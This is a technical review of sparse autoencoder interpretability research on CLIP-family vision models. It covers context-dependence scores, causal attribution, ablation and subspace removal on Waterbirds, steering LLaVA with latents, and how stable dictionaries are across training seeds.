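Ro and colleagues noticed that outliers in CLIP often jump to other patches when the picture shifts slightly. They turned this into a score for single latents, the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS). For CLIP-L/14-336px, which divides an image into 24 × 24 patches, the procedure is:

1. Find the five ImageNet validation images that activate the latent most strongly.
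2. Resize each image to 25 × 25 patches and take two crops of 24 × 24, one from the top left and one from the bottom right.
3. Run both crops through CLIP and the SAE, and keep the latent's activations on the 23 × 23 patches that the crops share.
4. Rescale each of the two activation maps so that its values sum to 1, and compute the earth mover's distance (EMD) between them.

The EMD treats the first map as piles of earth that have to be rearranged into the second. Moving a share m of the activation over a distance of d patches costs m × d, and the EMD is the lowest possible total cost. The score is

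CDS = (1 / 5D) Σ EMD(M₁, M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are the rescaled maps for one image and the sum runs over the five images. D is the diagonal of the shared region, here 23√2 or about 32.5 patches, which makes scores comparable between models with different grids.

The shared patches have identical pixels in both crops. Only their positions in the grid and a strip of surroundings at the edges differ. If a latent responds to what a patch shows, its map should hardly change.

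Suppose the shared region is 4 × 4 patches, so D is 4√2, or about 5.66. A snow latent that is equally active on the same three snowy patches in both crops has an EMD of 0. Another latent is active on a single outlier token, which moves three patches to the right in the second crop. All of its activation has to move three patches, so the EMD is 3. If this happens in three of the five images and the outlier doesn't move in the other two, the average EMD is 9/5 = 1.8 and the CDS is 1.8/5.66, or about 0.32.

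Ro and colleagues interpret a low CDS as a sign of local information and a high CDS as a sign of information from the wider image. A high CDS is good evidence that a latent does not simply describe the patches where it is active, but a low CDS is much weaker evidence that it does, for two reasons.

A latent that is equally active on every patch of a night scene has the same flat map in both crops, so its CDS is 0 even though it may well represent the whole image. A latent can also depend on a distant object without its map changing between crops. For example, a latent may be active on snowy patches only if there is a husky somewhere in the picture. If both crops contain the husky, the latent's CDS is low even though it is a conjunction unit.

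### High-CDS latents in three CLIP models

Ro and colleagues trained SAEs on patch tokens from the last layer of three CLIP models. Most latents had a CDS near the low end, with separate smaller peaks at higher values, and the team set a threshold between them for each model. The table also shows the average activation of each group on ordinary tokens and on outlier tokens:

| CLIP model | All latents | High-CDS latents | High-CDS group, ordinary / outlier | Low-CDS group, ordinary / outlier |
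|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 24,576 | 7,247 (29%) | 1.7 / 83.5 | 31.5 / 10.4 |
| L/14 | 32,768 | 4,881 (15%) | 2.7 / 171.6 | 52.4 / 25.4 |
| L/14-336px | 32,768 | 10,445 (32%) | 8.9 / 173.7 | 50.9 / 89.3 |

The percentages depend on thresholds of 0.14, 0.20 and 0.13, which the team chose from the histograms. The threshold corresponds to an average movement of about 4.2 patches for both L/14 models and about 2.6 for B/16. The higher share in B/16 than in L/14 may therefore come partly from a stricter standard for counting a latent as low-CDS.

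The link with outlier tokens is much clearer. In every model, the high-CDS group is barely active on ordinary tokens and very active on outliers.

The meaning of these latents is less certain. The top images for the high-CDS examples often looked less coherent than those for low-CDS latents, though some shared a broad theme. The latents may represent general properties that very different pictures share, but some may mainly reconstruct the length of the outlier vectors. For the CLIP models, the SAEs used an average of only 13 to 16 latents per outlier token, compared with about 30 per token overall, and still reproduced the outliers' directions almost perfectly. This would be easy if outliers shared a large component regardless of the picture.

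### Removing local and global latents

To find out what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted its part of the SAE reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained linear models on the result. The three tasks were assigning one label to each image (ImageNet), labeling every pixel of a scene (ADE20K), and estimating the distance to every point in an indoor scene (NYUd, where lower numbers are better).

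| CLIP model | Latents removed | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | NYUd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | None | 74.8% | 25.9% | 0.884 |
| B/16 | High-CDS | 75.5% | 26.0% | 0.862 |
| B/16 | Low-CDS | 64.9% | 11.7% | 0.948 |
| L/14 | None | 80.8% | 26.7% | 0.803 |
| L/14 | High-CDS | 81.3% | 26.4% | 0.799 |
| L/14 | Low-CDS | 78.3% | 13.9% | 0.888 |
| L/14-336px | None | 80.7% | 24.9% | 0.806 |
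| L/14-336px | High-CDS | 82.1% | 24.0% | 0.789 |
| L/14-336px | Low-CDS | 82.9% | 15.5% | 0.883 |

Removing the low-CDS latents clearly hurt results on ADE20K and NYUd, as expected if they carry local detail. ADE20K overlap fell by 38 to 55%, while removing the high-CDS latents hardly changed it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the low-CDS group is two to six times as large as the high-CDS group and the team reports no test that removed equally many random latents. ADE20K includes background classes such as sky and water, but the published averages do not separate them from objects.

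Removing the high-CDS latents improved ImageNet accuracy in all three models, but only by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and each figure is the best of five training runs. Ro and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier can use the remaining information more easily. In L/14-336px, removing the low-CDS latents improved accuracy even more, so that model's high-CDS latents must contain plenty of information about the class.

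These results do not establish which latents CLIP itself uses. For ImageNet, the team trained a new classifier on the average of the patch tokens. CLIP computes its embedding from the CLS token alone, so changing patch tokens after the last layer does not affect the embedding. The NYUd test also gave the linear model an unmodified copy of the CLS token, which could have supplied some of the global information the team had removed.

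In L/14-336px, many background patches have long vectors, which remained long when Ro and colleagues removed the high-CDS latents. The model's low-CDS latents were also more active on outlier tokens than on ordinary ones, unlike in the other two models. Ro and colleagues conclude that L/14-336px has learned localized latents for background regions. Some of these could respond to snow or water, but the evidence comes from the lengths of whole patch vectors, so they could equally respond to any smooth surface.

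### Tracing an activation back to its causes

Moving the crop can show that a latent describes something other than its own patch, but not what that something is. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) address this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* with a method called Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). CaFE starts from a latent's activation at one token and works backwards through the SAE encoder and the layers of CLIP, at each step dividing the activation among the inputs that contributed to it. This gives every patch p of the original picture a score A(p), which estimates how much that patch contributed to the activation.

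One example from Han and colleagues is a latent in CLIP ViT-L/14 that they call "Despair". In one picture, its activation is highest on a patch of floor in the background, but the scores point to spilled pills elsewhere. They report that the latent is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the activation map could mistake it for a floor latent.

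To check the scores, they started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original in order of importance, measuring how quickly the latent's activation returned. It returned faster when they ranked patches by these scores than by the latent's activation. The difference was smaller, but still present, for latents that are active on the thing they represent. The test supports the ranking, though a few patches on a blank image are very different from the pictures CLIP saw in training.

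Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand, looking for those whose most active patches did not match the patches that caused the activation. The early layers had few, all active only on the CLS token. The number peaked at about 14 in layer 22 of 24. With a sample of 100, the true share in that layer could easily be anywhere from 8 to 22%, and the team acknowledges that such judgements are subjective. The similarity to the 15% of high-CDS latents in L/14 may mean little, because the two studies used different dictionaries, layers and criteria.

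Neither study reports how many of these latents concern scenes. For a candidate scene latent, one could calculate how much of the evidence comes from outside the object:

background evidence = Σ |A(p)| over patches outside the object / Σ |A(p)| over all patches

A true snow latent should score close to 1 for a husky in snow, while a husky-in-snow latent should score lower because it also needs the husky. The score could therefore distinguish the two even in a collection where every snowy picture contains a husky, which top-activating images can't do. But the scores are estimates, so one should confirm the result by covering the husky and measuring the activation again.

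### Latents that are active everywhere except on the object

Activation maps can also mislead more systematically. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2-B with four register tokens. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents for classification was active across the surroundings but not on the animal.

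The maps of these "Elsewhere" latents look like those of background detectors, but when Fel and colleagues removed the animal from the picture, the activation in the surroundings disappeared. They interpret such a latent as meaning roughly "the object is in this picture, but not here". A rabbit latent of this kind could be active on grass in every top image and easily be labeled "grass". In a set of images showing each object on each background, however, its activation would change with the object and not with the background.

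An Elsewhere latent would probably have a low CDS too. Both crops contain the rabbit, so the latent would stay active on the same patches around it. Tracing the activation back to its causes or covering the rabbit should expose the mistake.

These results are for DINOv2, and no published study seems to have tested for Elsewhere latents in CLIP. They could also arise there, because CLIP's background patches can contain information about the object, and its training rewards only a good embedding of the whole image, so a patch token doesn't have to describe its own patch. Until someone runs the test, a CLIP latent that is active all around an object could be either a scene latent or an Elsewhere latent for the object.

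### Should a scene latent be local or global?

A snow latent could reasonably be local, because snow is visible in individual patches. But snow is hard to distinguish from a white bedsheet using only one patch, so some dependence on context is useful, as long as that context is not an object that often appears with snow, such as a husky.

Other scene properties need evidence from a larger area. A patch of tiled wall could belong to a kitchen, a bathroom or a subway station, and a dark patch could be the night sky or a black coat. A good kitchen or night latent would have to combine evidence from many patches, and it could be active on any of them. Choosing only low-CDS latents would favour latents for materials such as snow and water and might discard those for kinds of place.

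DINOv2 offers some evidence that models store global scene properties away from the patches they come from. Besides the Elsewhere latents, Fel and colleagues found hundreds of latents that are active only on the register tokens. Their examples respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. OpenAI's CLIP models have no registers, so they may store similar properties in outlier tokens, where they would appear as high-CDS latents in an SAE. Nobody has shown that CLIP's high-CDS latents include any for night or kitchens.

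The activation map is of little use for a global latent, and a single number per image would be a better basis for the crossed test. The maximum over patches is a better choice than the average, which would almost erase a latent that is active on one outlier out of 576 tokens. But outliers tend to occur in plain areas, so a snowfield may produce stronger outliers than a cluttered kitchen, and a latent that responds to outliers in general could be mistaken for a snow latent. The test should therefore include plain backgrounds without snow, such as a studio wall or a clear sky.

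## What happens when scene latents are removed or amplified

Ablation tests whether CLIP uses a latent. Researchers set the latent's activation to zero and compare CLIP's outputs before and after. If the outputs change, CLIP was using something the latent contributed.

The change doesn't reveal what that something was. Suppose CLIP labels a duck on a lake "waterbird" and gets it wrong once a latent is off. The latent might represent lakes, ducks, or only ducks on lakes. The four combinations in Waterbirds can help to tell these apart. If water counts as evidence for "waterbird" and land as evidence for "landbird", removing an ideal latent of each kind should change accuracy as follows:

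| Latent removed | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Falls | No change | Rises | No change |
| Land | No change | Rises | No change | Falls |
| Waterbird | Falls | Falls | No change | No change |
| Waterbird on water only | Falls | No change | No change | No change |

If removing a scene latent changes nothing, CLIP may still use the property that latent represents. For example, it may have several latents for water, and the remaining ones may be enough to keep the answer the same.

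### Ablating water latents in every layer

Joseph and colleagues ran this kind of test in all 12 layers of CLIP ViT-B/32. For the residual stream after each layer, they had three SAEs with 49,152 latents each: one with an L1 penalty and one TopK SAE, both trained on ImageNet, and a TopK SAE trained on Waterbirds. They selected every latent that met this condition on the training images:

average activation on water images > average activation on land images + τ

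They then set all the selected latents to zero at once. They tried thresholds τ from 0.000001 to 1 and chose among them on the validation set. The strict rule looked for the threshold that was best for both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed rule put the worst group first and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. For the L1 SAE, the test accuracies in percent were:

| Layer | Worst group, strict | Worst group, relaxed | Overall, relaxed | Worst group, random latents |
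|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 22.43 | 22.43 | 68.81 | 22.43 |
| 0 and 1 | 22.43 | 22.43 | 68.81 | 22.43 |
| 2 | 24.61 | 24.61 | 68.99 | 22.43 |
| 3 | 24.14 | 33.96 | 68.86 | 22.43 |
| 4 | 23.21 | 27.73 | 70.19 | 22.12 |
| 5 | 22.74 | 36.60 | 70.07 | 22.43 |
| 6 | 22.43 | 33.18 | 70.04 | 22.27 |
| 7 | 22.43 | 28.66 | 70.62 | 22.43 |
| 8 | 22.43 | 24.92 | 71.30 | 22.43 |
| 9 | 22.74 | 22.74 | 70.19 | 22.43 |
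| 10 | 22.43 | 22.27 | 68.73 | 22.43 |
| 11 | 22.43 | 23.83 | 69.12 | 22.59 |

The random latents in the last column belong to the relaxed condition.

The best strict result, 24.61%, is a very small gain. The worst-group percentages all fit a group of 642 images, the size of each of the two waterbird groups in the test set, so the gain is 14 images. It is also the best of 36 combinations of layer and SAE, of which five raised worst-group accuracy, two lowered it, and 29 left it unchanged. The main results table pairs the 24.61% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but the appendix shows that the two figures come from different SAEs. The relaxed result, 36.6%, is a larger gain, 91 images.

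Joseph and colleagues applied the same procedure to the raw neurons. Overall and worst-group accuracy stayed at exactly 68.81% and 22.43% in every layer, under both rules. They conclude that the SAE represents the background more finely. But removing even one coordinate of the residual stream would probably change a few of the 5,794 answers, so the search most likely chose thresholds that selected no neurons because no other threshold helped enough. If so, the control doesn't show that removing raw neurons has no effect. Removing them did help a little on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where blond hair is a misleading clue to gender. Under the relaxed rule, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 80.56% with raw neurons and to 86.67% with SAE latents.

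Removing random latents had almost no effect on the worst group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because few latents are active on any one patch token, so removing random ones usually changes little. A fairer control would match the random latents to the selected ones by how active they are, but Joseph and colleagues don't mention doing this.

### Which birds should benefit

The selection rule, as written, picks only latents that are more active on water. Removing them should help CLIP classify landbirds on water. However, the worst group is almost certainly waterbirds on land, since its size fits a waterbird group and CLIP normally does better on waterbirds when they are on water. Water latents should be nearly inactive in pictures taken on land, so removing them should barely affect the worst group.

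The result for the ImageNet TopK SAE in layer 2 fits this prediction well. Overall accuracy rose from 68.81% to 71.95%, or 182 more images classified correctly, while the worst group had five fewer. Removing random latents from the same SAE lowered overall accuracy to 64.2%. The rule may therefore have found real water latents whose removal helped landbirds on water, even though the drop in worst-group accuracy looks like a failure. This is a guess, because separate accuracies for all four groups are not available.

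The relaxed result in layer 5 is harder to explain. CLIP classified 91 more images correctly in the worst group but only 73 more across the whole test set, so it must have lost a net 18 in the other three groups. The ablation could have caused this by making CLIP slightly more likely to answer "waterbird" for every picture, without removing any information about the background. Alternatively, the selected set may have included land latents. The caption to the example images mentions both land and water backgrounds, so the team may have applied the selection rule in both directions. CLIP would classify landbirds less accurately on both backgrounds under the first explanation, but only on land under the second.

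### Bird latents that pass as water latents

There is a more basic problem with the selection rule. Since 95% of the training birds are on their usual background, about 85% of the water images show a waterbird, compared with less than 2% of the land images. Consider three latents that have an activation of 1 when their concept is present and 0 otherwise:

| Latent | Average on water images | Average on land images | Difference |
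|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird | 0.852 | 0.016 | 0.836 |
| Waterbird on water only | 0.852 | 0 | 0.852 |

Any threshold below 0.83 selects all three. A higher threshold wouldn't help in practice, because real latents differ in how strongly they activate, and a strong waterbird latent would outscore a weak water latent.

Joseph and colleagues describe no step that controls for the type of bird when selecting latents. Choosing the threshold on the balanced validation set offers some indirect protection, because removing waterbird latents would make waterbirds harder to recognise. This can rule out a bad threshold, but it can't remove the bird latents from a set that also contains water latents. If a threshold low enough to catch most water latents also catches waterbird latents, the harm from removing the waterbird latents could cancel the benefit of removing the water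 latents, which might explain why the strict rule achieved so little.

A small change to the rule would largely solve the problem. One could compute the difference between water and land separately for each type of bird and use the smaller of the two:

score = min(ā(waterbird, water) − ā(waterbird, land), ā(landbird, water) − ā(landbird, land))

Here ā is the average activation for a combination. The water latent scores 1 and the other two score 0. The training set has very few waterbirds on land, so the averages would be more reliable if computed on the validation set, with separate images held back for choosing the threshold.

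### Do diffuse properties separate best in early layers?

For Waterbirds, layer 2 worked best under the strict rule and layer 5 under the relaxed one. For blond hair, layers 7 and 8 worked best under the strict rule and layer 9 under the relaxed one. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse properties such as land and water are easiest to separate in earlier layers, before the network entangles them with other things. More localised properties such as blond hair may be easier to separate in later layers.

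This is plausible, but it rests on one diffuse property and one local property, from datasets that differ in many other ways. The results could also reflect when CLIP moves information between tokens. Removing water information from the patches in layer 3 stops it from reaching the CLS token, which determines CLIP's answer. By layer 10, much of that information may already be in the CLS token, in a form that the selected latents don't capture. An early ablation could then work better even if a late layer separates water from birds just as cleanly.

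The early latents may also not represent water as a scene, since earlier layers tend to represent colours and textures. A latent for smooth blue areas would be much more active on lakes than in forests, so removing it would weaken the background's influence in Waterbirds, but it would not respond to a muddy river. The crossed test could measure how selective the latents in each layer are without any ablation, preferably for several diffuse properties, such as snow, fog and night.

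### Removing land words from SpLiCE

Bhalla and colleagues targeted land instead of water in their Waterbirds experiment. They trained a linear classifier on the word weights that SpLiCE gives to each image, then removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.60 for waterbirds on land and fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for landbirds on land.

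Both changes are in the direction expected from removing land. There are no figures for the two groups on water, where removing land words should make little difference. A large change there would have suggested that the words also carry information about birds.

The experiment tested what the new classifier uses, not what CLIP uses in zero-shot classification. The classifier may rely on bamboo more than CLIP does, because nearly every training image with bamboo showed a landbird. *From What to How* found such a difference on ImageNet, where spurious visual cues misled linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings more easily than they misled CLIP when it classified images by comparing them with text.

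The same appendix gives the average weight of "bamboo" for each type of bird:

| Type of bird | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.0196 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Waterbird | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The weight of "bamboo" depends mostly on the background, although the bird has some influence. In the training set, the weight is 28 times as high for landbirds as for waterbirds, which makes "bamboo" look like a landbird concept. Most of that difference disappears in the test set, where half the birds of each type are on land. If "bamboo" has no weight in water scenes, its average weight in land scenes is about 0.020 with a landbird and 0.016 with a waterbird. This is a small piece of evidence for object invariance, but both objects are birds, and "bamboo" is a word from SpLiCE's dictionary, not a learned latent.

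### DIAL removes a whole subspace

A latent's direction can overlap with the directions of other latents, so zeroing it may leave much of the background in the embedding. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore remove a subspace instead. Their method, DIAL, works on CLIP's final embedding and uses the Matryoshka SAE that Zaigrajew and colleagues designed:

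1. CLIP's zero-shot answers divide the images into those with and without a land background, and do the same for water.
2. Each latent gets a score for each background. The score is the difference in its average activation between the two sets, multiplied by the cosine similarity between its direction and the text embedding of the background.
3. DIAL keeps the latents with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, until they account for a share α of the total.
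4. It weights their directions by how well they agree with the average direction, drops the weakest, and finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors Q that span the rest. The edited embedding is

e′ = ê − λQQᵀê

Here ê is the SAE's reconstruction and QQᵀê is its part in the subspace. For Waterbirds, λ is 0.9, so DIAL removes 90% of that part. It edits an image only when the nearest class average or the most similar images suggest a different label from the predicted one.

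Suppose an embedding is the sum of a snow latent with direction (1, 0) and a winter latent with direction (0.8, 0.6), each with an activation of 1, so the embedding is (1.8, 0.6). Zeroing the snow latent leaves (0.8, 0.6), which still points mostly towards snow. Projecting out the snow direction leaves (0, 0.6). Yalavarthi and colleagues found projection much more effective than zeroing in their experiments. But if the second latent represented huskies and its direction also leaned towards snow, projection would remove part of the husky latent's contribution too. Zeroing is therefore better for finding out what a single latent does, even though projection is better at removing a property.

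The Waterbirds accuracies in percent, before and after DIAL, were:

| Model | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 68.48 → 71.88 | 41.37 → 52.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.72 → 82.60 | 31.93 → 68.69 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 85.60 → 88.47 | 51.09 → 63.86 |
| EVA02-E/14 | 76.95 → 76.78 | 37.85 → 56.65 |
| SigLIP | 80.92 → 80.54 | 61.37 → 66.16 |

Only about half of the large improvement in ViT-L/14 comes from removing the subspace alone. When DIAL edited every image instead of just the doubtful ones, worst-group accuracy was 51.56%. The rest of the gain depends on choosing images that CLIP has probably misclassified, which is unrelated to scene latents. Removing a random subspace of the same size from the same images would be a useful control.

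The latents' activations mattered much more than their similarity to the text. For ViT-L/14, selecting latents by similarity alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 50.29%, while selecting them by the difference in average activation alone gave 68.85%, slightly more than using both. Joseph and colleagues used a similar rule. The risk of selecting bird latents is smaller for DIAL if it computes the difference on the test images, where type of bird and background are independent. Some risk remains because CLIP classifies which images show water, and a duck may make it more likely to classify an image as water.

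The results give little reason to think that CLIP has one latent for land and one for water. DIAL needed latents that account for 65 to 75% of the total score, compared with 30% on CelebA. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture. The dictionary also made a large difference to worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14, which was 41.51% with a BatchTopK SAE, 56.01% with an SAE that learns an activation threshold for each latent, and 68.69% with the Matryoshka SAE.

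A method can score well without background latents. Ideal Words, which averages text prompts over different backgrounds and uses no SAE, reached 60.28% with ViT-B/32 and 64.17% with ViT-L/14.

Yalavarthi and colleagues describe their latents as largely monosemantic because the average MS was 0.56 for ViT-B/32 and 0.43 for ViT-L/14. They say scores of 0.4 to 0.5 correspond to 65 to 70% agreement with human judgement. But the user study they rely on measured how agreement varies with the difference between two scores, so its results can't be used to convert a single score into a level of agreement. The averages also cover the whole dictionary, not just the latents that DIAL removes.

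### Estimating a latent's effect on the output

Removing tens of thousands of latents one at a time takes a long time. *From What to How* estimates the effect of each from a single forward and backward pass. Let y be the cosine similarity between an image and a caption, and a the activation of a latent. The latent's attribution is

R = a · ∂y/∂a

This is a linear estimate of how much y would fall if a were zero. The researchers used SAEs with 30,000 latents, trained on the CLS token after the last layer.

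In the toy case from the first section, a dog in snow is at (2, 1) and the caption "dog" is at (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.45. The snow latent has an activation of 2 and an attribution of −0.36, so it lowers the similarity to "dog". Setting it to zero raises the similarity to 1, an increase of 0.55 compared with the estimated 0.36. The predicted label doesn't change, because the similarity to "bus" at (0, −1) falls from −0.45 to −1. An attribution for one caption is therefore not enough to establish that a background latent affects a choice between two labels. Showing this for Waterbirds would require the difference between the latent's attributions for "waterbird" and "landbird".

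The researchers checked the estimates on 5,000 ImageNet images by removing latents in order of attribution. Similarity to the correct label fell faster than when they removed the most active latents first. In ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, they found signs that a very active latent may contribute nothing to the similarity or even reduce it. Selecting water latents by activation, as in the Waterbirds ablations, can therefore include latents that don't affect the answer.

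Of the 232 problem cases found, 57 involved spurious visual cues, and the others involved ambiguous words, compound nouns or writing in the image.

### Red backgrounds in pictures of skin lesions

In its most detailed case, *From What to How* trains a linear classifier on the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin images, to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from other lesions. Two of the most influential latents for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the test images made the classifier more likely to predict "not melanoma", so accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

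They corrected this by retraining the classifier, not by removing the latents. They took the average embedding of non-melanoma images on which one red latent was strongly active and subtracted the average for those on which it was weakly active. This gave a direction u for redness. During training, they shifted each embedding x by a random amount along it:

x′ = x + 0.5(p − 0.5)u, with p drawn at random between 0 and 1

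The new classifier could not rely on redness as easily. Adding red to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

This is good evidence that the original classifier used redness, but it doesn't establish that the latent represents the background, because the researchers changed the red channel of the whole image, including the lesion. The retrained classifier treated the same latent as evidence for melanoma, which the researchers consider valid if the redness is in the lesion itself. Reddening the lesion and the surrounding skin separately would show which one the latent responds to.

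### Why the gains are not comparable

The Waterbirds interventions differ in almost every respect that affects the result:

| Study | Model | What the team removed | Classifier | Accuracy in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues, strict | ViT-B/32, layer 2 | Latents more active on water | Zero-shot | 22.43 → 24.61 (worst group) |
| Joseph and colleagues, relaxed | ViT-B/32, layer 5 | Latents more active on water | Zero-shot | 22.43 → 36.60 (worst group) |
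| Bhalla and colleagues | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, final embedding | Words for land | Linear, trained on Waterbirds | 48 → 60 (waterbirds on land) |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | ViT-B/32, final embedding | Subspace for land and water | Zero-shot | 41.37 → 52.82 (worst group) |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | ViT-L/14, final embedding | Subspace for land and water | Zero-shot | 31.93 → 68.69 (worst group) |

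The studies' results are harder to compare because their baselines differ. Two of the studies used zero-shot classification with ViT-B/32 and started with almost the same overall accuracy, 68.81% and 68.48%, but their worst-group accuracies were 22.43% and 41.37%. Different prompts could explain this. A prompt that makes CLIP more likely to answer "landbird" lowers accuracy on waterbirds and raises it on landbirds, so overall accuracy can stay about the same. The prompt also affects how many images are close enough to the decision boundary for an ablation to change the answer.

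The studies also used different information. Joseph and colleagues used the true backgrounds to select latents and the true groups to choose the threshold. Bhalla and colleagues chose their words knowing that the land backgrounds in this dataset were forests. DIAL used no labels, only descriptions of the two backgrounds. On ViT-B/32, the relaxed ablation, the SpLiCE edit and DIAL eliminated surprisingly similar shares of the original errors in the group each study reports (18%, 23% and 20%, respectively). With so many differences between the studies, this could easily be a coincidence.

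The earlier results on ablating location heads, removing rotated concept directions and retraining the encoder come from still other models and procedures. A proper comparison would use the same model and prompts throughout, report results for all four groups, and include controls that remove equally active latents unrelated to the background.

### Amplifying a latent

To test amplification, Joseph and colleagues set individual latents in layer 11 to an activation of 150 on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Of the 12,000 latents they tested, 1,322 had a concentrated effect on the output, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. One latent, which seems to concern the ground, favoured "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", but also "rings", "mouse" and "shell". The team thinks the vocabulary may lack the right word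 for it. They also point out that a latent can have a concentrated effect by promoting two unrelated words, so a strong effect doesn't prove that a latent has a single meaning. A successful ablation doesn't prove this either.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* steered LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP's image encoder. The researchers inserted an SAE after layer 22 of the encoder and fixed one latent at a chosen value on every token, leaving the language model unchanged. They gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a pencil latent, the poem began to include attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else.

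To measure the effect more systematically, they asked LLaVA for one-word descriptions and compared the word for each latent with the 16 images that most strongly activate it. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259 on the white image and from 0.211 to 0.263 on ImageNet photographs. Random pairs of images and class names averaged 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase from steering was about half the difference between random and correct pairs.

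Setting a latent to a negative value can suppress its concept. With a knife latent turned down this way, LLaVA first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then left them out, but still mentioned the strawberries and the board. This differs from ablation because the SAE never produces negative activations, so a negative value adds the opposite of the latent's direction, which may have a meaning of its own.

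Most of the examples are latents for objects. The closest to scenes are those for rainbows and shipwrecks, which changed the titles LLaVA invented for scientific articles. Neither example tests whether a latent can change a picture's setting without changing its main object.

### What a scene version would have to show

The toy case shows why amplification could be useful. A bus in a kitchen is at (−1, −1). Adding 3 units of the snow direction (1, 0) gives (2, −1), which is a bus in snow. Adding 3 units of the husky-in-snow direction (0.89, 0.45) gives about (1.7, 0.3), which is snow with a faint dog and no bus. Ablation could not reveal this difference because neither latent is active in the original picture.

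One could test CLIP with two sets of captions, one for settings and one for objects. Turning up a snow latent should make an image more similar to the "snow" caption, whether it shows a bus, a mailbox or a dog, without changing which object caption is most similar. Turning the latent down for a picture of a husky in snow should remove the snow from the representation and leave the husky. For LLaVA, one could ask separately where the picture was taken and what its main object is. A latent would fail the test if changing it made CLIP match a picture of a bus to the "husky" caption, or made LLaVA stop mentioning the bus.

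The latent should be amplified only within the range it reaches on real photographs, because at high enough values even a perfect snow latent would drown out the bus, as the pencil latent did with the love poem. Raising latents for other settings by a comparable amount would show how much of the damage to the object comes from the size of the change.

Success would be evidence only about the latent's direction. Amplifying a latent could add snow and nothing else to any picture, even if the latent normally activates only when a husky is present. The latent would therefore also have to pass the crossed test on unedited activations.

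## Why scene concepts split and change between dictionaries

A latent could pass all of these tests and still be the product of one training run. SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed, and different seeds can give different dictionaries for the same CLIP vectors. If a snow latent appears with one seed but not another, it is weak evidence that CLIP itself has a snow unit. A scene neuron should therefore also reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary with a new seed.

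### Agreement between seeds in CLIP

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested this on CLIP ViT-B/16. They trained each kind of SAE three times on ImageNet, using CLS and patch tokens from the second-to-last layer. To compare two dictionaries, they paired up the latents so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They then calculated the average cosine similarity of the paired directions and the average correlation between the paired latents' activations. With about 32 active latents per token, the results were:

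| Method | Similarity, 3,072 latents | Similarity, 6,144 latents | Similarity, 12,288 latents | Correlation of activations, 12,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Matryoshka | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| ConSDL | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

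Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, choosing each one to explain what the earlier ones did not. ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning) is the team's own method.

Agreement fell as dictionaries got wider for every method. It was lowest for the Matryoshka SAEs, which use the same kind of nested dictionary as the SAEs with some of the highest MS values. Some similarity arises by chance. In tests on synthetic vectors with the same number of coordinates, dictionaries that recovered almost none of the true directions still had a similarity of about 0.15 between seeds. The chance level for CLIP is probably higher because its vectors are less evenly spread, so 0.29 is a poor result.

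ConSDL has no encoder. For each CLIP vector, it searches for the activations that minimise the usual loss with the current dictionary, then adjusts their sizes without the sparsity penalty. Choi and colleagues suspected that ordinary encoders make dictionaries inconsistent because they estimate activations inaccurately in a single pass. In a synthetic test, they kept a trained L1 dictionary fixed and replaced its encoder with this kind of search, which raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.83 to 0.98. In the widest CLIP dictionaries, with about 128 active latents per token, around 9,000 ConSDL latents had an average similarity above 0.7 to their counterparts, compared with 4,000 for the standard SAE.

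A high average similarity can be misleading, though. ConSDL also penalises latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. Without this penalty, the average similarity in the widest dictionary rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the latents were near-duplicates.

A stable latent can also be wrong. Across the synthetic tests, dictionaries that agreed between seeds had usually found the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. But in one setting, the matching-pursuit dictionaries had a similarity of 0.60 to each other and only 0.25 to the true directions. Their activations hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.12. A snow latent should therefore count as stable only if both its direction and its activations are similar in every run.

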